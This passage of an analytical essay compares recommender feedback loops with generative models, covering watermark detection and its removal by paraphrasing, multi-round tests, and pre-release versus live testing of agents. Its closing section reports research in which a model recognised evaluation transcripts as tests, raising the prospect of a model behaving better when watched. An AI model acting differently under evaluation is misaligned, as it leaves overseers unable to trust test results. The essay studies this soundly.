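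A small invented case shows why the two questions need separate answers. Suppose two models sample faithfully. In the human data for model A, 10 per cent of answers take a minority view, and in the data for model B, 30 per cent do. Each new version of a model trains half on its own human data and half on the other's output. The shares then settle where

a = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × b and b = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × a

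which gives 16.7 per cent for A and 23.3 per cent for B. Retraining settles quickly and neither model gets stuck, but the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to under 7. Someone who uses both models to get a second opinion has lost most of what made it a second opinion, and neither company would see anything wrong in its own results.

### Measured harms were smaller than feared

Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that AI has so far caused too little damage to justify alarm by arguing that recommenders have measurably increased polarisation and degraded public knowledge. The experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X support this only in part, since most found no effect on political attitudes. Trivedi and colleagues also write that YouTube users consistently move towards more extreme content, but the comment data they cite can't show that the algorithm caused it.

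Critics have also weakened the case that training on generated text leads to runaway model collapse, and generated articles hardly changed the accuracy of answers in the Naver experiment. The most dramatic predictions about generative models probably deserve the same doubt as rabbit-hole claims about recommenders.

The small effects may be specific to politics, though, where persuasion is difficult. Few people have a settled opinion about database libraries, and a developer who accepts an agent's choice may never see an alternative. If influence is strongest where people know and care least, the experiments tested a subject on which people are unusually hard to influence.

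Trivedi and colleagues add that waiting for proof is risky, because a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are undeniable. That is a good reason to measure early, but it applies to almost any technology, so it isn't evidence that the harms of this one will be large.

### Substitutes for the exposure log

A recommender's log records both what the system showed and who saw it. The company behind an assistant can log its answers and the pages its search returned, but not a blogger publishing an answer in between. Analyses of the logged answers can also be incomplete. Williams and colleagues had to leave out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and all traffic from the programming interface that other companies' software uses. A marketer who generates thousands of pages automatically probably uses that interface.

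A watermark could link a text to the model that wrote it. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of human text, about 100 will be favoured, give or take 7. If the model raises this to 130, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 70,000 texts. Unlike an ordinary AI detector, the key also shows whose model wrote the page, so a company could recognise articles its model wrote among its search results.

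Editing weakens the mark quickly. If someone rewrites half of the words, the expected count falls to 115, which about 2 per cent of human texts would reach by chance. The web snapshots Visokay and colleagues used average 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. If people had written every page, a scan of one snapshot at that threshold would wrongly flag about 30 million pages, compared with roughly 20,000 at the stricter threshold. Paraphrasing the page with another company's model removes the mark altogether, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave it out. Code allows less choice of words, so it can carry only a weaker mark.

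Provenance records attach a statement of origin to a file, sometimes with a digital signature. They work only while they stay attached to the content, and copying a paragraph into a website's editor removes them. They work better for code. Claude Code, for example, labels the changes it co-authors, and millions of these labels are already on GitHub. But a missing label proves little, since a developer can remove it or use a tool that adds none.

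Researchers can use dated archives without anyone's cooperation. Visokay and colleagues used old snapshots to correct for false alarms, but their estimates for 2019 still ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent across six groups of sites ranked by PageRank, when the true share must have been close to zero. The method can therefore overestimate the share by a few percentage points for some kinds of site, which is small compared with a rise of more than 20 points.

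However, an archive can't establish who wrote a particular page. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding. Even if a detector's errors cancel out over millions of pages, it can still be wrong about one author.

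An archive also doesn't record what people read. PageRank can serve as a rough substitute, because it estimates how often someone who follows links at random would land on a site. Across all the snapshots, the best-connected sites had 4.2 per cent of the pages and 30.2 per cent of the estimated visits. These sites also have the least generated text, so people who follow links probably see less of it than the 24 per cent average. An assistant doesn't follow links at random, so the closest equivalent of an exposure log would be a record of the pages it retrieved, checked for a watermark. This check would cover only one company's model and would miss text that people had reworked.

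### Tests that run for several rounds

Most tests of generative models use each question only once. Dean and colleagues give a simple model of boredom that shows what such tests can miss. A viewer's attention span in the next period is half the current one plus the quality of the video, and watch time is quality times attention span. With videos of quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2.

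Suppose a new system recommends videos of quality 0.8. In the first period, watch time falls 20 per cent, from 2 to 1.6. The viewer's attention span then shrinks, and watch time falls to 1.44, 1.36 and eventually 1.28, a total loss of 36 per cent. A one-round test would measure little more than half of the damage.

Several surveys call for longer tests. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) says that short tests cannot capture drift in performance or the cumulative effect of an agent's decisions, and cites a simulated town and 600-turn dialogues as early examples of longer ones. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) proposes tracking how fast quality changes over rounds of training on generated data. The early rate can be misleading. In the extended coin example, temporary and lasting effects looked almost the same for three rounds.

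A test needs more than new questions to measure feedback loops. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks that keep generating new tasks still score each task separately, so nothing the model does in one affects the next. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) proposes sampling test questions from real use, testing throughout training, and following agents through simulated environments. Sampling from real use keeps a test up to date, but the samples still reflect how people behaved with the previous model.

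In Trivedi and colleagues' formal definition, an evaluation consists of a test distribution D and a scoring rule. It is static if D stays the same whatever system π is tested, and dynamic if D depends on π because others respond to it. A dynamic test for the imaginary newspaper would need a simulated sports editor.

One proposal sets several conditions for a valid dynamic test. The simulated parties must adapt strategically rather than at random. Designers must decide how far each party anticipates the others, state what kind of equilibrium they are measuring, and make scores comparable between runs. According to the same proposal, no existing method meets all of these conditions.

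SlopCodeBench partly meets this need because each agent must build on its own earlier code, but nobody else in the test responds to what the agent does. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar benchmark that chains 98 stages of development, over which agents' pass rates fall from 80 to 38 per cent. Generative recommenders produce an identifier for the next item instead of scoring every item. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) reports that researchers had judged them mainly on accuracy and efficiency, and tests them in a loop with language models playing the users. Simulated users are inexpensive, but they may favour the same items as the recommender more than people would.

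Obtaining the simulated responses is the harder problem. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to calibrate them against real deployment, but the data for this exist only once a similar system is in use. A dynamic test is therefore likely to be more useful for a company's later coding agents than for its first.

### Can tests before release be enough?

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why prediction falls short: a new system creates situations that have never occurred, people may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many parties to model together. Their claim is strongest for responses nobody has thought of, such as networks of fake experts writing listicles for chatbots, because engineers can't test for them. Engineers can simulate the kinds of response they already know, and the exposure game did predict that writers would crowd into football.

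Recommenders also supply the best reply, which is that companies can find problems after release. Live tests on the Swiss news site showed the weakness of a popularity ranking that had looked best offline. Researchers found symbiosis bias in a running service and designed experiments to reduce it. Facebook learned from Polish and Spanish parties what its ranking rewarded, and by October 2020 it had cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. On this view, tests before release need to catch only the worst faults, because companies can find the rest by measuring after release. OpenAI's forecasts also fit this pattern, because Williams and colleagues check them against real conversations.

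The recommender precedent is less reassuring about how quickly companies correct problems. Facebook corrected its ranking almost three years after changing it, and the correction removed a reward but left up everything that parties had posted in the meantime. Waiting worked tolerably well because a bad ranking does its damage gradually and the company can replace it overnight.

The case for relying on live measurement is weaker for agents, which take actions, than for recommenders, which only rank items. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, while 100 million real conversations would contain about ten cases. If the fault is a bad ranking, about ten people see a dull page. If the fault is an agent deleting a company's records, even one case may be unacceptable, and live measurement can find it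 only after the records are deleted.

Testing agents in advance is also harder. Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding everything an agent could interact with is often impractical, but that running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Their compromise is to have another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no extra help, and 49.5 per cent when the imitator had the original code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to online services. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The same model played both the imitator and the judge, though, so it may have missed faults that a person would notice.

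Ranking and acting differ partly in degree. Programmers can undo most of an agent's edits, and a company can withhold permission for edits they can't undo until it has watched the agent do safer work. The recommender precedent supports releasing agents in stages, starting with reversible actions. It offers little help with irreversible actions, because recommenders take hardly any.

The missing situations do occur in recommenders, and they fall into recognisable kinds: data that the system selected for itself, users who change, and producers who adapt. Engineers can look for each of them in a generative model. The probability and size of the harm can't be inferred from recommenders, because they depend on the properties in the table.

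The recommender precedent also does not show whether a trained model has goals, or what they are. A recommender can concentrate a market or shift people's interests without aiming to, and the selection effects that Krueger and colleagues found did not require planning either. So neither harmful nor mild feedback is evidence about whether a model's goals are harmful.

Generative models can also make a test misleading by recognising that they are being tested, which an ordinary recommender can't do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. In alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8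 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Replaying real conversations brought all such rates to within 2.6 times those of live traffic. A recommender ranks items by the same rule in a test log and on a live page, so decades of offline evaluation provide no experience with a system that might behave better because it has recognised a test.
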